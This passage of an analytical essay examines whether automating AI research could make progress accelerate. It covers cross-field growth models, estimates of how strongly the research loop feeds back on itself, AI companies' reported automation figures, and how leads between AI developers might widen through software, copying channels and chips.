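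Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and Ord argues that a minimum round length of this sort would prevent a formula from reaching infinity. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. More efficient training would also let a model reach a given level sooner.

### When several fields speed one another up

If software's own r is below 1, AI progress could still accelerate with help from other fields. Davidson and colleagues model a network in which progress in one field raises research productivity in the others, and higher output pays for more research.

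The idea is easiest to follow with two fields. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of chips, and leave out constants:

S' = S^p × H^u

H' = S^v × H^q

Here p and q measure how each field's own level affects its progress, while u and v measure the help it gets from the other. If p and q are below 1, neither field can accelerate while the other stands still. Suppose that chips improve k times as fast as software, in proportional terms. The growth rate of software then rises if u × k is greater than 1 − p, and the growth rate of chips rises if v is greater than (1 − q) × k. Some value of k satisfies both if

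u × v > (1 − p) × (1 − q).

For example, suppose p and q are both 0.6, so that each field on its own takes 32% longer for each doubling than for the last. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If u and v are both 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.36, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If they are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and growth slows. Unequal help can also be enough, since 0.8 in one direction and 0.3 in the other gives 0.24. But each field has to help the other. If better software speeds up chip design and better chips do nothing for software research, the left-hand side is zero.

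With more fields, the same condition applies to the whole table of effects between them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, which measures how strongly growth across the network feeds back into itself, must exceed 1. If output is reinvested in both capital and research, the eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when b + r does.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors make output infinite within six years. Human bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The six-year figure is the point at which a formula diverges, not a forecast. The 5% figure is more informative because it suggests that automation in the rest of the economy can help cause this divergence long before AI does most of the work there.

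Explosive growth in this model requires the return on investment to rise as all the stocks grow together. The network of fields as a whole must have increasing returns, though no single field needs them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* defines increasing returns too loosely, as each dollar spent on running AI eventually returning more than a dollar of output. Any profitable investment does that, even in an economy that grows at a steady rate.

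Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler route. The supply of AI labour depends on the product of software, chip design and the number of chips, so the values of r for the three loops can be added. For chip design, Forethought starts from an r of about 5 for all research inputs and multiplies it by 60%, the share due to thinking. It then doubles the result because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to about 4 because the easiest gains have gone. It puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with software alone, 75% with chip design included and 90% with robots building the chips as well. These probabilities are judgements rather than calculations. The loops are also not independent, because all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

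The wider feedback loops, which include building chip factories and data centres, are also slower. A company can use new software the same day, but a chip factory takes years to build. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the software loop already sustains itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, derives from many tests. If software efficiency triples in a year, the index rises by about seven points. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, seven points would nearly triple research effort. With r at 1, that is roughly enough to triple efficiency again, so 15% per point is the threshold for the loop to sustain itself.

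They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a year's gain of seven points would raise research effort by about 85%, well short of a tripling.

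The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. Speeding up people's work also matters less when much of research consists of running experiments. If labour counts for a third of research effort, roughly its share of the cost of training models in one estimate, even a fourfold speed-up gives 3%.

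However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If research became three times as productive over the last eight points alone, the present figure would be about 15%, close to the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. At an r of 1.9, the highest central estimate for the three AI subfields, it falls to about 8%, just below the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it could soon sustain itself. Their evidence that the loop is getting stronger is better than their evidence for any particular distance from the threshold.

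### What the companies report

Most of the evidence for a strengthening loop comes from AI developers. Anthropic says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early that year. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared AI with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model, Mythos Preview, beat them 64% of the time.

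None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, research would only become twice as fast, even though AI wrote 100% of the code. Lines of code are an even poorer measure, because an AI system may write ten lines where a person would have written three. The 26% is closer to what matters, but Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

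The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a related objection in September 2026, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*. He argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat, which is hard to reconcile with a rapidly strengthening feedback loop. Such tasks are closer to the work that limits progress than most of what the companies publish, though flat results at one company would not rule out faster progress elsewhere. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

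AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes that both use computing. If each uses half the total, and AI reduces one to almost nothing, overall efficiency about doubles and then stops improving, which would look like a burst of acceleration followed by a stall. Progress could also speed up in AI research, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, but hardly change in work that needs slow feedback from the world. AI progress would then accelerate without speeding up economic growth much.

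### Leads of a few months

Leads in AI have been short so far. One way to measure them is to compare the leading models with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed by about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

These are delays, so the gap widens when the leader speeds up, as with industrial countries. The table assumes that a leader and a follower have the same chips and never learn from each other. Software efficiency triples every year until AI takes over the research. This happens at the same level of efficiency in both, so the follower reaches it four or seven months later. The entries show how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the follower's.

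| Leader's pace of progress | 4 months, r = 1.2 | 4 months, r = 1.9 | 7 months, r = 1.2 | 7 months, r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 times as fast | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 times as fast | 17 | 8 | 78 | 19 |

At today's pace, a follower could make up for a four-month delay by using 44% more chips. Once the leader is progressing ten times as fast, the follower would need 8 to 17 times as many chips. Ord expects self-improvement to widen a lead of a few months in this way, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small gap in technical skill between companies could lead to a large gap in power.

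The short delays of recent years do not show that followers copy quickly enough to prevent this. If progress is close to exponential, two companies that share nothing stay the same number of months apart indefinitely, and so do two companies where the follower copies just enough to keep the gap from growing. A measured lag of four months is therefore weak evidence of how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The earlier copying threshold suggests that a small lead that is stable now could grow once progress speeds up, unless copying speeds up too.

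Lags between public releases may also understate the real ones. If a leader uses a model in its own research for six months before releasing it, and a rival completes and immediately releases an equally good model four months after that release, the rival is ten months behind. Because companies use their most relevant systems internally first, much of AI research could become automated before outsiders could tell.

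### Which channels would stay open

Knowledge passes between AI companies through published research, employees who change jobs, and models trained on a rival's outputs. Automation would affect each of these differently.

Companies can largely choose whether to publish their methods. Publishing a method helps all of a company's rivals, so the company has more reason to keep it secret when a few months' lead is worth more. However, rivals can learn some facts without publication, for example by seeing that a product works. They then know that the problem has a solution, which can save them many failed attempts.

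Hanson thought that staff moving between firms spread secrets around Silicon Valley, but such moves could become much less important if research is automated. Trammell observes that AIs that do research, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor. He mentions this as a reason why automated research might progress faster, but it would also remove one way that followers have kept up. If AI had done most of the research, the remaining human staff might also know less about how the newest systems work.

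Training on a rival's outputs works only if the rival sells access to its model. It also tends to pass on the model's abilities more readily than the knowledge of how its developer achieved them. A follower that copies this way may match the leader's latest product without being able to make the next one. But if the copied abilities include AI research, the follower gains automated researchers of its own, and the gap in research speed narrows too.

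Stealing the model itself would get around most of these obstacles. A stolen model could start doing research for the thief immediately, without the years of learning that imitators of industrial machinery needed.

### Chips and money

A follower with all of the leader's algorithms still needs chips to run them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer's chips could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, at today's running costs. A rival with half as many chips could run half as many AI researchers. The leader would get less than twice the rival's results if AI researchers duplicated one another's work, and close to twice if experiments were the bottleneck.

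A lead in software can also turn into a lead in chips. In the economic feedback modeled by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. They note that this feedback applies to a single company as well as to the whole economy. Chips do not leak to competitors as an algorithm can. For now, though, AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so a follower that convinces investors can expand without having the best product. Investors might become less willing to fund followers if they believed that the leader was pulling away.

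Some obstacles to acceleration would also limit leads. If coordination problems keep extra AI researchers from being useful, a leader with millions more of them gains little. If large experiments are the bottleneck, a company's rank would depend more on its stock of chips than on its secrets, and a country could defend its position with export controls even if everyone knew the same methods.

A state's lead can matter even if the state is not ahead in everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of a modest lead in military research or operations that becomes decisive in cyberspace. But it calls such effects uncertain. The spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and better AI could make relations between states more stable in areas where defence is easier than attack.
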